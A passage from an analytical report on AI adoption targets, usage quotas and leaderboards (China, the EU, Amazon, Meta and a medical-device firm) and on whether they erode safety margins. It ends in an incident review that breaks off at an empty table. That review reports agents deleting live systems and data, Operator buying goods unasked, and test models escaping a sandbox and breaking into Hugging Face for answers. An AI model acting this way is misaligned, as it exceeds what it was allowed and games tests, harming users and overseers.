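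Around the same time, government agencies and state-owned firms, including the largest banks, received notices warning them not to install OpenClaw on office devices, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026). Some offices had to report existing installations for security checks and possible removal. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026) adds that some employees could not install it even on personal phones that used the company's network. Reuters could not immediately verify the notices, according to Parashuraman's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), but they were consistent with public warnings. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* describes guidelines from the industry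 ministry's vulnerability database and a separate central bank warning about AI in finance.

The districts carried on after the emergency team's warning. Four days later, on 14 March, Longgang held an OpenClaw conference with the AI company Moonshot, whose engineers installed the agent free for visitors. Free installation presumably reached many people who would not know how to change a weak default setting.

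Wuxi's draft included safeguards. It required cloud platforms that offered OpenClaw to block its access to sensitive data directories, and the zone was to explore a compliance centre for matters such as sending data abroad. Blocking directories does limit leaks, since an agent can't leak a file it can't open. But the rule didn't cover copies on personal laptops, and it wouldn't stop the agent from sending an ill-judged email or buying the wrong thing. The Chinese versions that Tencent, Huawei and others released that month have a similar gap. They run on Chinese models and keep data on domestic servers or the user's own machine, which addresses the worry about data going abroad but doesn't make the agent less likely to delete the wrong folder.

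### Did the 70% target cause it?

There is some evidence that it did. All the drafts that Baptista describes were presented as part of "AI plus" plans, in line with national priorities. According to Cheng, the districts also deliberately tied their subsidies to actual usage, and they are moving from competing for firms and jobs to competing over how many agents run within their borders.

But local governments had also rushed to adopt AI before the State Council published the 70% target in August 2025. Nikkei Asia's *OpenClaw becomes latest AI craze for China's local governments* reports that early that year they raced to use the Chinese model DeepSeek to draft documents and answer the public. This is about the closest the episode comes to a natural experiment, and it suggests that local officials will rush to adopt a fashionable AI tool with or without a numeric target.

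An official in an eastern province told Nikkei Asia she thought many of the moves were "simply following the trend", and that anyone who didn't talk about AI all the time might seem to lag behind. Her province had little AI industry to build on, so its only realistic option was to add more uses for AI. She also said her government had pushed DeepSeek frantically the year before and had since mostly switched to Doubao. She is one anonymous official, but her account fits the pattern of near-identical drafts within a week.

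Regional differences are also evidence that the target was not the main cause. The 70% target applies to the whole country, yet Beijing and Shanghai offered no OpenClaw incentives in March. Both cities already had strong AI companies and perhaps less need to advertise. If the notices to banks and state firms were real, the central government was also discouraging use of the agent in the organisations it controls most directly. A government that badly needed to reach 70% would be unlikely to do this, although it may have preferred a domestic agent to a foreign one.

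A political signal without a number may have mattered more than the 70% target. The National People's Congress, China's legislature, opened on 5 March, two days before Longgang's draft. The government's work report for the year called for faster promotion of smart devices and agents, according to 祝 (2026), in *智能体互联网从概念走向落地，首套国家级标准体系出炉*. Longgang's draft cited a recent central government report, which may well have been this one. The public also already loved the tool, and worries about unemployment made one-person companies attractive. These three factors are enough to explain the rush. The 70% target probably gave officials a respectable way to present plans they would have made anyway.

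The subsidies threaten the safety margin more directly than the target does, because they go to the people who decide whether to deploy agents. Longgang offered companies up to 2 million yuan a year for buying or building OpenClaw-based agents. The refund agent that completes 98% of its tasks correctly loses an average of about 1 per task when a failure costs 99. A subsidy of 2 per task would give its owner a profit of about 1 per task, but customers would suffer just as many failures. To avoid this, a district could pay for testing, or pay only once an agent has passed a test.

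### The Opinions of May 2026

Two months later, on 8 May, the internet regulator, the NDRC and the industry ministry issued Implementation Opinions on agents. An official from the internet regulator described them as a way of carrying out the AI+ Opinions and mentioned the 70% target in the same answer. The official also listed the risks of agents with high autonomy and wide permissions: leaks of private data, unauthorised actions and loss of control.

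Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes a full translation of the framework. The most useful part for safety covers who makes which decisions, where the regulators call for clear boundaries between three levels. They did not assign particular actions to any level, so the examples in the table are only illustrations.

| Level | Who decides | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
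| Reserved for the user | The user alone | Taking out a loan |
| Needs authorisation | The agent, once the user has agreed | Paying a bill |
| Autonomous | The agent, though the user can find out and overrule it | Sorting files into folders |

Under this scheme, OpenAI's Operator would have treated a second-level decision as a third-level one when it bought eggs without asking. The user keeps the final say even over autonomous actions, but that helps little once an email has been sent. The levels will therefore protect people only if the third excludes irreversible actions. An adoption target creates pressure to include them, since each request for permission takes time and makes the agent less convenient.

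The regulators also want stricter treatment for riskier uses. In sensitive sectors, they will determine where agents may operate and can require filing, testing and product recalls. For entertainment and office work, they rely mostly on companies to assess themselves. This division is reasonable if an agent is used only where its maker said it would be, but an office agent with access to a company's payment system is no longer low-risk.

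Another principle is to start with easy uses and move step by step to harder ones. The Chinese text, published by the China newsletter Sinocism, uses the phrase 先易后难, literally "first easy, then difficult". This is good advice for anyone who has to meet a percentage target. But the same document lists 19 application areas, and some of them, such as medical diagnosis, court work and government approvals, don't seem like easy places to start.

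### How binding are they?

Accounts differ on the Opinions' legal force. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls them guidelines, while Zhao's *China's new AI rules* groups them with two other measures as part of a shift towards more detailed, operational rules.

The Chinese title supports Xinhua's word, because it calls the document a 实施意见, or "implementation opinions", whereas binding rules from Chinese ministries normally have titles such as 规定 ("provisions") or 办法 ("measures"). Under China's Administrative Penalty Law, a document that ranks below a formal rule cannot create a fine. The translated text has no penalties and no start date for duties. A company that ignored the three levels of decision would not be breaking the law for that reason alone.

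It might still be unwise. The regulators can enforce existing data and cybersecurity laws against the same company, and they plan mandatory standards for fields including healthcare and transport. Geopolitechs sums up the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way", which seems fair. How well it works depends on whether the binding rules are in place before agents are widely used.

One such rule came within six months, when the industry ministry extended its network-access controls to agents pre-installed on devices, according to 东方财富网's *AI观察｜手机里预装的智能体要“持证上岗”了* (2026), a reprint of a People's Daily Online article. Manufacturers need network approval to sell a phone in China, so this is much closer to a release gate than anything in the Opinions. It also covers the easiest way to reach 70%, which is to ship an agent on every new phone. Days before the article appeared, a state research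 institute had listed unauthorised action among the ten main risks of agents. It described an agent that finds and uses higher-level credentials without asking and leaves no approval record. How much the new control helps will depend on whether the approval tests cover such behaviour or only the paperwork.

### Targets in Europe and the US military

The EU's Digital Decade programme, adopted in 2022, also sets a target for at least 75% of companies to use cloud computing, big data or AI by 2030. As in China, the target combines technologies with very different risks, and a firm that only rents online storage can count towards it. But the EU also runs a regular survey with a published definition of AI use, which found that about 20% of firms with ten or more employees used AI in 2025. Governments have to submit plans for reaching the goals, and the European Commission reviews their progress,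 but companies aren't fined if they don't use AI.

The US Department of Defense's target is a deadline rather than a percentage. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to become able to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release.

| Government | Number | What counts | Limit on testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Over 70% by 2027, over 90% by 2030 | Smart devices, agents "and the like", with no published measure | None stated |
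| European Union | 75% of companies by 2030 | Use of cloud computing, big data or AI | None |
| US Department of Defense | 30 days after a model's release | New models ready to deploy | 30 days for each model |

Of these, the American deadline affects the safety margin most directly, because testing has to start again with each new model. Showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 takes 2,995 failure-free runs, or about 100 a day for 30 days, which leaves no time to fix anything. That is feasible for short office tasks, and much of the work can start early if the developer shares the model before release. A month is very little time to test tasks that take days or where a failure could kill someone. The deadline is safest if meeting it only requires giving staff the new model for drafting and research, and agents that act on military systems have to pass a separate test with no fixed date.

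## AI usage targets inside companies

A company can measure its employees' AI use far more precisely than a government can measure a country's, because its own systems log every query. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) used such logs in *When Less Is More* to study a Chinese medical-device company that fined employees for using its AI assistant too little. They had the full text of each query, so they could estimate how much of the recorded use was filler. Their study provides the most direct evidence available on the effects of a usage quota.

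### A quota of 200 queries a month

The company, which the researchers call MedTech Corp, has about 9,000 workers in 46 branches. On 1 March 2025, it gave the roughly 5,000 employees outside production access to a chat assistant. The assistant ran on DeepSeek's language models and drew on the company's technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. With it, a salesperson could prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes instead of 40 to 60. Yet by the end of March, only 14.8% of employees had tried it.

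On 31 March the chief executive's office ordered all employees to submit at least 200 queries a month. Anyone who fell short got a formal warning the first time. If they kept falling short, the company fined them 200 yuan (about $28), roughly 2% of average monthly pay.

By the end of April, 46% of employees had used the assistant at least once, and by the end of June, 59.1% had. Such a large jump in one month is hard to explain without the quota, so this is decent evidence that a target can get people to start using a tool. There is no comparison group, though, because every branch got the quota on the same day, and some people would have tried a month-old tool anyway.

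After three months, about 41% of the employees covered by the order had not submitted a single query. The fine was small, and some branches may not have collected it.

Employees who used the assistant rarely did much more than the quota required. In a given month, 12% of active users submitted exactly 200 queries and 95% submitted no more than 220. Many also waited until the end of the month. Each of the last few workdays accounted for 7% to 8% of the month's queries, compared with about 3% for each workday early in the month.

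The researchers had a language model classify each query as related or unrelated to the employee's job. Their examples of off-task queries include one about whether cooking deep-sea fish in an air fryer destroys the omega-3. On 1,000 queries, the model's labels agreed closely with those of three people (a Cohen's kappa of 0.815, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Under the 200-query quota, 31% of queries were either off-task or exact repeats of the same employee's earlier queries that month.

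The true share of filler was probably higher than 31%, because a question repeated with one word changed didn't count as a repeat, and a plausible question about medical devices counted as work even if the employee had no use for the answer. Some exact repeats may have been honest attempts to get a better reply, but those would not cluster just before the deadline, as the repeats did.

### Cutting the quota to 100

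Branches complained that 200 queries took too much time, and in July headquarters lowered the quota to 100 without checking the available logs to see what employees had been asking. It announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice, and branches interpreted the memo differently. Of the 42 branches in the main analysis, 19 switched to the new quota in July, eight switched later in the year, and 15 were still enforcing the old one at the end of December.

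This muddle created a natural experiment, which Gong and colleagues analysed with a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose employees in a branch that switches go from 95 queries a month to 75, while employees in a branch that keeps the old quota go from 95 to 104 over the same period. The first branch fell by 20, but without the switch it would presumably have risen by 9 like the other one. The estimated effect of the switch is therefore −29. (These numbers are invented.)

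With many branches and ten months of data, a regression does the same job:

queries = employee's usual level + effect of the month + β × switched + error

Here "switched" is 1 if the employee's branch has adopted the lower quota and 0 if it hasn't, so β is the effect of the lower quota. The employee's usual level accounts for lasting differences between people, and the month effect accounts for anything that affected the whole company, such as a holiday. The method works if the branches would have followed parallel trends without the change in quota.

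The table shows the main estimates for each employee in a month, and a second set that lets each branch follow its own trend.

| Outcome | Effect of the lower quota | 95% confidence interval | Effect, with separate branch trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| All queries | −28.7 | −42.9 to −16.9 | −32.0 |
| Repeated or off-task queries | −26.0 | −33.1 to −19.0 | −23.3 |
| Other work-related queries | −2.7 | −14.2 to 7.5 | −8.7 |
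| Sales (sales staff only) | +7% | +1% to +15% | +8% |

Total use fell by 30% of its average level, and filler made up about 90% of the fall. The number of highly specific work queries, those that named a particular product and a particular customer or problem, rose by 11.5. Gaming continued under the lower quota, where 11% of active users submitted exactly 100 queries and 18% of queries were still filler.

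Branches were not randomly assigned to switch. Those that switched had used the assistant more beforehand, at 88 queries a month per employee compared with 67, although with so few branches that gap could be chance. A lasting gap like this doesn't bias the estimate. Different trends would, but the two groups had been moving in parallel before the switch. When the switching dates were shuffled among branches 1,000 times, the real estimates for total use, filler and sales lay far outside the range the shuffled dates produced. A method designed for staggered dates gave similar results.

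The claim that the company lost almost nothing useful is less certain. The interval for work-related queries includes a loss of 14 a month, and when each branch is allowed its own trend, these queries account for 27% of the fall instead of about 10%. The average also combines two opposite changes. Employees whose totals had been close to 200 cut their use by about 59 queries a month, about 20 of them work-related. Everyone else submitted 14 more work-related queries and 13 fewer filler ones. The 20 lost queries may have been filler that looked like work, but there is no way to tell from the logs.

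### Did filler cost the company sales?

The 7% rise in sales is based on data from just over 500 salespeople in eight branches. It held up under the obvious checks, including dropping each branch in turn and using a statistical test suited to small numbers of branches. The natural interpretation is that salespeople stopped wasting time on the quota and went back to selling.

But the direction of this result is more credible than its size, because 7% is a large gain for the time saved. Salespeople submitted about 28 fewer filler queries a month, which at two minutes each frees less than an hour. Gong and colleagues also report that, across all months, each extra filler query was associated with 0.025% lower sales. At that rate, 28 fewer queries would raise sales by 0.7%, a tenth of the estimate. The correlation may understate filler's effect on sales if salespeople submitted most of it in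 the last days of the month, when they needed to close deals. Or something else may have changed in those branches at the same time, such as how hard managers pushed on other things.

The study measured no errors or incidents, which is its biggest limitation as evidence about safety margins. The tool was also a chat assistant that couldn't change anything, so a pointless question about fish used only a little computing and a minute of somebody's day. The study is strong evidence that a quota produces gaming, but not that it makes AI use less safe. The sales result comes closest to showing that, because if filler questions displaced selling, they could also displace checking, as multitask theory predicts. But the researchers couldn't see whether employees used the assistant's answers, let alone checked them.

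### Leaderboards at Amazon and Meta

Amazon's goal of having more than 80% of developers use AI each week is easy to meet, since a developer needs only one prompt a week to count. Leaderboards, which the company began using to track token consumption in early 2026, seem to have created more pressure than the goal did. According to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, which draws on the Financial Times, some staff used an in-house tool called MeshClaw to create agents and run them on unnecessary tasks.

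The rankings officially had no bearing on performance reviews, but employees doubted this. One told the Financial Times that "managers are looking at it". Another told 404 Media that they had cheated after management said they weren't using AI enough.

A leaderboard is worse than a quota in that it gives people no reason to stop, since someone else can always overtake them. Under MedTech Corp's quota, hardly anyone went past 220 queries. Tedium also limits how much filler people type by hand, but an agent can produce it all night.

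An employee, not management, created Meta's "Claudeonomics" leaderboard. *'That doesn't sound very healthy'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that it ranked about 85,000 workers by token use, and that their total passed 60 trillion tokens in one 30-day period. That averages about 700 million tokens per worker, which is the length of several thousand novels and more than anyone could type in that time. Token totals usually include text that a model rereads at every step of a task, so an agent on a long job can use a huge number of tokens while producing very little.

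| Measure | What it counted | Consequence for staff | What the company did later |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedTech Corp's quota | Queries a month | Warning, then a fine | Halved it after complaints |
| Amazon's 80% goal | Developers using AI each week | None in reviews, officially | Added a measure of useful AI-written code |
| Amazon's Kirorank leaderboard | Activity on Kiro, its AI coding platform | A visible rank | Shut it down by June 2026 |
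| Meta's Claudeonomics | Tokens | A visible rank | It came down after press coverage |

KPMG's reported goal is for employees to use AI on 75% of workdays. This is harder to inflate than a token count because running an agent all night doesn't add to the number of days counted, but an employee can still meet the goal with one trivial prompt a day.

Amazon gave two explanations for closing its leaderboard. It told staff that the leaderboard had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use AI, according to 404 Media. Tilo (2026) reports in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* that the company also said the leaderboard was a beta version and had never been a formal or approved tool. These explanations are hard to reconcile, and several employees suspected that the real reasons were cheating and cost. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff, "Please don't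 use AI just for the sake of using AI."

In its October memo to engineers, the company calls token use and tool adoption "deeply flawed" as metrics, but still describes them as a reasonable way for engineers to think about their careers. It argues that heavy use has gone together with better results, and that teams which don't adopt AI are falling behind. This may be true, but strong teams often try new tools early, so the correlation doesn't show that more use would help a weak team. The analyst Gil Luria, whom Roytburg quotes, makes a better case for incentives when he says that most people won't change how they work without one.

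Two pieces of advice in the memo should help. The first is that managers should look at the heaviest 10% of users as well as the lightest, to see whether the heavy use produces anything. The second is that an engineer who finds that AI doesn't help with a task should write down why and tell their manager, who should treat this as a finding rather than a failure by the engineer. This gives engineers an acceptable way to miss the target, much as English doctors could admit a patient they were unsure about, but it will work only if managers sincerely accept such reports.

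Amazon's newer measure, "normalised deployments", may carry more risk than the token count it improves on. Tilo describes it as tracking engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code, which is much closer to what Amazon wants than token use. But the name suggests that code counts only once it reaches a live system. If so, engineers could game the measure by releasing unnecessary changes, which can break something, whereas gaming the token count wastes money.

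By June, Meta, Uber and AT&T were all capping employees' AI use, according to *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026). Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, had earlier said of an engineer who spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens, "Keep doing it. No limit." A cap removes the reward for needless AI use, but it could reduce the safety margin in another way, because testing an agent also uses tokens. A team that needs 299 failure-free runs but has tokens for only 100 may launch after 100. Companies with caps should probably exempt testing.

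### When agents do the filler

MeshClaw agents can trigger code deployments, sort email and act in Slack, so a pointless run can do damage as well as waste money. An agent run to raise its owner's leaderboard rank may have the same permissions as one doing real work, and its owner has less reason to watch it.

Completing a pointless task gains nothing, so v is 0. If failure does any harm, the break-even reliability, C/(v + C), is then exactly 1, which no agent achieves. In Anthropic's sample, about 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible. At that rate, 1,000 needless calls would include about eight irreversible actions. The real number is probably lower, since people trying to raise their token counts would presumably pick harmless jobs such as summarising old documents.

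Filler can also distort the evidence a company uses to judge an agent. Suppose an agent fails on 5% of real tasks and never on trivial ones. If 31% of its recorded tasks are trivial, as in the Hong Kong logs, its measured failure rate is 3.5%. The agent would then pass a release gate with a 4% limit without anyone falsifying a test result. This distortion may matter more than the stray deployment because it affects every later decision about what the agent may do.

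There is no documented case of tokenmaxxing leading to a faulty deployment or a lost file. Accounts of the practice at Amazon and Meta describe wasted computing and resentful staff. Amazon's outage of December 2025 happened before the token leaderboards existed, so they can't have caused it. The lack of cases is only mildly reassuring, because companies rarely publish the causes of small failures, and a log of a bad deployment wouldn't normally record that the agent's owner was trying to use more tokens. Still, the leaderboards ran for months among people who were openly competing on them, and a large accident would have been hard to hide.

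Staff complain about the quality of AI-written code. *Amazon is determined to use AI for everything* (Bansal, 2026) quotes a developer, Dina, who said that Kiro often produced flawed code and that her job was now mostly fixing what AI broke. She would correct the code or throw it away and start again. This is one person's account, but in it her review worked as a safeguard, although it took time, and it would be more worrying if she had been too busy to check the code.

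Removing a usage target wouldn't stop teams from rushing. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*, reports that a team in the company's cloud business took a new open-source AI model from concept to public release in under a week. Amazon's revised guidelines reward results for customers, and teams can also rush to deliver those.

### What usage counts miss

Good survey evidence seems to be lacking on how common usage mandates are, or how often employees skip checks to meet them. The nearest figures come from ActivTrak, which tracked people's computer use but did not ask about mandates. The figures deserve some caution because ActivTrak sells workplace monitoring software. It found that 57% of AI users spend less than 1% of their working hours in AI tools. Among more than 120,000 workers it tracked, 82% of AI users kept using the tools from one quarter to the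 next, but only about 2% had built them firmly into their work.

*Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026) cites these figures to argue that companies are measuring the wrong thing. Microsoft's dashboard for its Copilot assistant, for example, counts someone as an active user if they have taken one deliberate action with it in the past 28 days. Young proposes assigning a group of employees to a stage based on how often they return, whether they use the tool for longer tasks and whether those tasks succeed. In a simulation of two groups of 167 employees, at least 98% of each group became regular users, so their usage counts were almost identical. But a quarter of one group had gone on to deep use, compared with nobody in the other.

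The simulation proves little about real companies, because Young designed the simulated groups and the thresholds together. The thresholds, such as counting someone as a regular user after activity in three separate weeks, are proposals that nobody has yet checked against real results. Young acknowledges both points. The paper is more valuable for its account of what happens to usage counts once agents do the work.

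More adoption of a chat assistant means more queries, but successful adoption of an agent that runs on a schedule means people start it by hand less often. An engineer who sets up a reliable agent to run every night may not touch it for weeks, and would look the same in a count of human use as one who gave up on AI. A weekly target could push this engineer to invent a reason to use the tool.

Young suggests recording what happened to each piece of an agent's work as one of five outcomes. The table does this for two invented teams where someone is supposed to review every result the agents produce.

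| What became of the agent's work | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed and accepted it | 800 | 50 |
| A person overrode it | 80 | 0 |
| The agent passed the task to a person | 70 | 10 |
| It went through with no review | 30 | 930 |
| Someone abandoned the task | 20 | 10 |
| Total tasks | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The teams score equally on usage, and Team B is well ahead on tasks the agent finished, at 980 to 830. Yet Team B has almost stopped checking the agent's work. Young calls this rubber-stamping and points out that it looks best in ordinary usage data, with high completion, few handovers and no overrides.

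Even a recorded review may add little protection. The refund agent that completes 98% of its tasks correctly gains about 0.78 per task if a human approver catches nine failures in ten. If the approver catches only half, the gain drops to about zero, even though the agent and its usage are unchanged and every task still has a logged approval. A hurried reviewer could plausibly miss half. Young cites experiments in which clinicians with no usage target to meet followed incorrect advice between 27% and 42% of the time, depending on their expertise.

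Few companies could fill in such a table today. To detect an override, a system has to connect the agent's output to what a person did later, perhaps in a different program, and many systems don't. There are also no published figures for a normal override rate. A company could start by having someone recheck a random sample of approved work each week, which needs no new software and would show how many failures the approvers miss.

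Young expects Goodhart's law to apply to these measures too. Employees told to raise their override rate would probably start overriding a few harmless results each week to meet the target.

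## What incident records show

If adoption targets thin safety margins, some of the published accidents with AI agents should trace back to one. Several of these accidents did happen at companies with a usage goal, but many companies now have such goals, so some overlap would occur by chance. Four questions help to separate coincidence from cause:

- Was a target in force before the incident?
- Was part of the safety margin missing, such as testing, an approval step or a backup?
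- Is there evidence that the target is why it was missing?
- Would the failure probably have happened anyway?

An organization can have both an adoption target and a missing safeguard for years without one causing the other. Good evidence of a causal link would be an instruction to skip a check to meet the target, or a check that was removed soon after the target was set. Stronger evidence would be a higher failure rate in teams with a target than in similar teams without one.

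### The AWS cost tool, December 2025

The case people most often connect with an adoption target is a 13-hour disruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in mid-December 2025. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* draws on a Financial Times report, which cites four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a system that customers use. Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the service ran. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer running them and gave them the same permissions. Deleting and recreating the environment would normally need a second person's approval, but these engineers could go ahead without it.

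Amazon employees also described a second incident involving another of the company's AI coding tools, Amazon Q Developer. A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon said in a published rebuttal that the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Amazon had earlier told the Financial Times that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", so the dispute may be over whether that incident counts as an AWS event rather than whether it happened.

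The two accounts of the December outage conflict less than their tone suggests. In its rebuttal, Amazon did not deny that Kiro had deleted the environment, and the newspaper's sources did not say the outage was large.

The target was probably in force at the time of the outage. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon launched Kiro in July 2025, pushed employees to use it and set a goal of 80% weekly use. The article gives no date for the goal, so Amazon could have set it after the outage.

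Part of the safety margin was missing. Amazon said that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and it later made peer review compulsory for access to live systems. The distinction Amazon draws between user error and AI error hardly matters for a safety margin, because permissions and approvals are there to contain an agent's mistakes.

There is very little evidence that the target caused the gap. None of the employees quoted in these reports said anyone had waived approval to raise Kiro's usage. One prompt a week was also enough to meet the goal, so letting Kiro change a live system did not raise the usage figure. It is more plausible that the target contributed indirectly. When a company presses thousands of engineers to adopt a new agent within months, the agent reaches many systems before anyone has rewritten permission rules that assumed a human operator. The senior employee's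 remark fits this explanation. But Amazon also sells Kiro, so it had a reason to spread the tool among its own staff even without a target.

An outage of this kind seems fairly likely even without the adoption target, because Kiro would still have existed, the role would still have been misconfigured, and some engineers would have used the agent because they liked it. It seems less likely without the agent. A person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, as Amazon says, but it is unusual for an engineer fixing a fault in a cost tool to delete everything and start again. If Amazon's internal review covers when and why the engineer got such broad permissions, it might settle whether the outage would have happened anyway.

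Ordinary automation can do more damage than this. A 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025 disrupted Snapchat, Venmo and many other services, and Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software.

### Amazon's shop, March 2026

Three months later, Amazon's retail site had several serious outages. During the longest, customers could not check out or see prices for nearly six hours. Amazon attributed that outage to an erroneous "software code deployment". Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president who later told staff not to use AI for its own sake, asked engineers to attend a meeting about the site's recent problems.

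Amazon's briefing note for an engineering meeting about AI-related outages is the best document on this question, because managers wrote it for their own engineers and had no reason to make the company look careless. According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, they described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and "Gen-AI assisted changes". They listed among the contributing factors new uses of generative AI for which "best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established", so by their own account adoption had got ahead of the safeguards at a company with an adoption target.

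They did not write that the target was the reason, and Amazon disputes how much AI had to do with the outages. It told the newspaper that the review was "part of normal business". Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports that Amazon also said only one of the incidents directly involved AI tools, and that its root cause was an engineer acting on inaccurate information, not faulty AI-written code. Amazon's account considerably narrows the claim about AI's role, but one incident still involved the tools.

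Job cuts are a competing explanation for the outages. Several engineers had told the Financial Times that their units faced more urgent incidents each day because of lay-offs, and Amazon had cut 16,000 corporate jobs in January. Amazon denies that the cuts increased outages. If the engineers are right, the site might have failed about as often without an AI target, because fewer people were there to catch mistakes of any kind.

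Treadwell's remedy was to require a more senior engineer to sign off on any AI-assisted change by a junior or mid-level engineer. This restores a safeguard, but a usage target can weaken it again. Suppose a senior engineer reviews changes from eight juniors, who each make five AI-assisted changes a day, and a careful review takes 12 minutes. The reviews fill her eight-hour day. If a push for more AI use doubles the number of changes, she has to skim them or delay everyone's work.

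### Incidents at Replit, Meta and elsewhere

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit wiped a live database belonging to SaaStr, a business run by Jason Lemkin. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page lists this as a case of unauthorised destructive commands during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. The freeze was only an instruction, so the agent could still alter live data. Replit responded by automatically separating customers' test databases from their live ones, which strongly suggests that this safeguard had been missing.

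There is no sign that Lemkin or Replit had an adoption target. Lemkin was his own boss and was trying out a tool that interested him. Replit wanted customers, as start-ups do, and that may have been enough for it to release the agent before the separation was ready. Vanlightly argues in *Remediation* that being able to repair the damage an agent does is itself a safety requirement. Many products launch without that ability for ordinary commercial reasons.

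In March 2026, an internal AI agent at Meta reportedly gave advice that exposed sensitive data to employees who weren't authorized to see it. Someone presumably acted on the advice without noticing the error. Some Meta staff competed on a leaderboard for token use that year, but no public evidence shows that this made anyone quicker to trust the agent.

The AI Incident Database also lists a case in which an agent, Claude Cowork, allegedly deleted a folder holding 15 years of family photos while tidying the desktop of a user's wife. Nobody sets a usage quota for that kind of task, but the incident otherwise resembles the one at AWS. In both, an agent had more power than its routine task needed and deleted something without a second person's approval.

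In July, OpenAI disclosed one of the best-documented incidents of the second half of 2026. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment that month, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to find the answers to an internal test. Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems, one of which had gone unnoticed for months. These cases are useful comparisons because the models were being tested, so no usage figure was at stake. Containment still failed, although both companies know more about these systems than almost any customer does.

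What happened at the Swedish broadcaster TV4 is less clear. In October 2026, it postponed its version of *The Challenge*, a competition between reality stars, a month before the premiere. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent had deleted the finished season after the production company gave the agent access to the server that held it (Örn, 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*). TV4 confirmed a "technical breakdown" but said it knew nothing about AI. It later blamed "the human factor" (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*) and denied that an agent was responsible (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*).

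Accounts differ on who deleted the season, but the backup failed, and editors have to cut the programme again from the raw footage. With a working backup, they would have lost only an afternoon under either account. No adoption target is known, but the premiere was a month away, and deadlines can also lead people to cut corners.

### Microsoft's email outage

In November 2026 many commentators blamed AI for a failure before anyone knew its cause. Microsoft's email and office services went down for many customers at 16:20 UTC on 12 November, and the disruption lasted almost 24 hours. By the next day, Hindustan Times' *The big Microsoft outage, AI and a comprehension debt* (2026) had linked the outage to the worry that agents write code faster than engineers can review it. *Microsoft discovers AI can't keep the email going* (Gongloff, 2026) tied it to AI and to lay-offs. *The Trump White House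 is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the US Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said of a run of outages at banks, airlines and Microsoft, "I believe that it's the SI", meaning superintelligence.

*Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) summarises Microsoft's preliminary report, which describes a much more ordinary failure. A July update to the gateway servers, which pass traffic to the email system, contained a defect that made processor cores queue for the same resource until the server froze. The defect was worse on newer machines with more cores. Microsoft's load tests had concentrated on weaker machines with fewer cores, so the update passed and ran without trouble for more than three months.

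On 12 November, nearly 14% of the gateway capacity was already out of service when traffic from Teams, the company's chat and meeting service, moved onto the same gateways. The final version of Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) also lists the North American peak as a condition. The company would normally cope with all three at once. But when a server froze, its traffic moved to the others, which then hit the same defect. Losing 14% of the servers raises the load on each remaining one by about 16%, and losing half doubles it. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding.

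Part of the margin was missing because the tests did not cover the hardware on which the defect was worst. No published evidence links that gap to an adoption target. Even if an AI tool had helped write the July update, that would not show that a target was the reason, or that a human author would have avoided the defect, since engineers were writing this kind of bug long before coding agents existed.

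On 13 November, Microsoft said the problem was "not related to cyber or AI / agents", according to Windows Central's *"We are deeply sorry" Microsoft apologizes for major outage*. This denial deserves some caution because Microsoft sells agents and made the statement a week before its final report. The detailed technical account is better evidence because outside engineers can check whether it makes sense.

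Some of the other outages that month were linked to AI, but not to its adoption. Bank executives and National Security Agency officials told Congress that organisations were rushing out security updates because AI models had found so many flaws. Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, quotes a congressional official who said that they were pushing through more patches at once than the system was designed for. He includes Microsoft in the same list of outages, although its fault dated from July. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, thought that the outages probably had no common cause. If the executives and officials are right, organisations cut testing time because they feared attack, much as they might to meet an adoption target.

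The outage did lead to a numeric target, though for resolution time rather than AI adoption. Landymore (2026), in *Microsoft Declares "Code Red" After Disastrous Outage*, reports that Microsoft now aims to resolve global incidents within an hour, partly by using more AI agents to diagnose them. Agents could be useful here, because engineers had exchanged more than 11,000 messages while searching for data across separate systems. It will be safer if the agents only read the data and a person makes the repairs.

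### The incidents compared

| Incident | Target in force? | Missing part of the margin | Evidence that a target caused the gap | Likely without a target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
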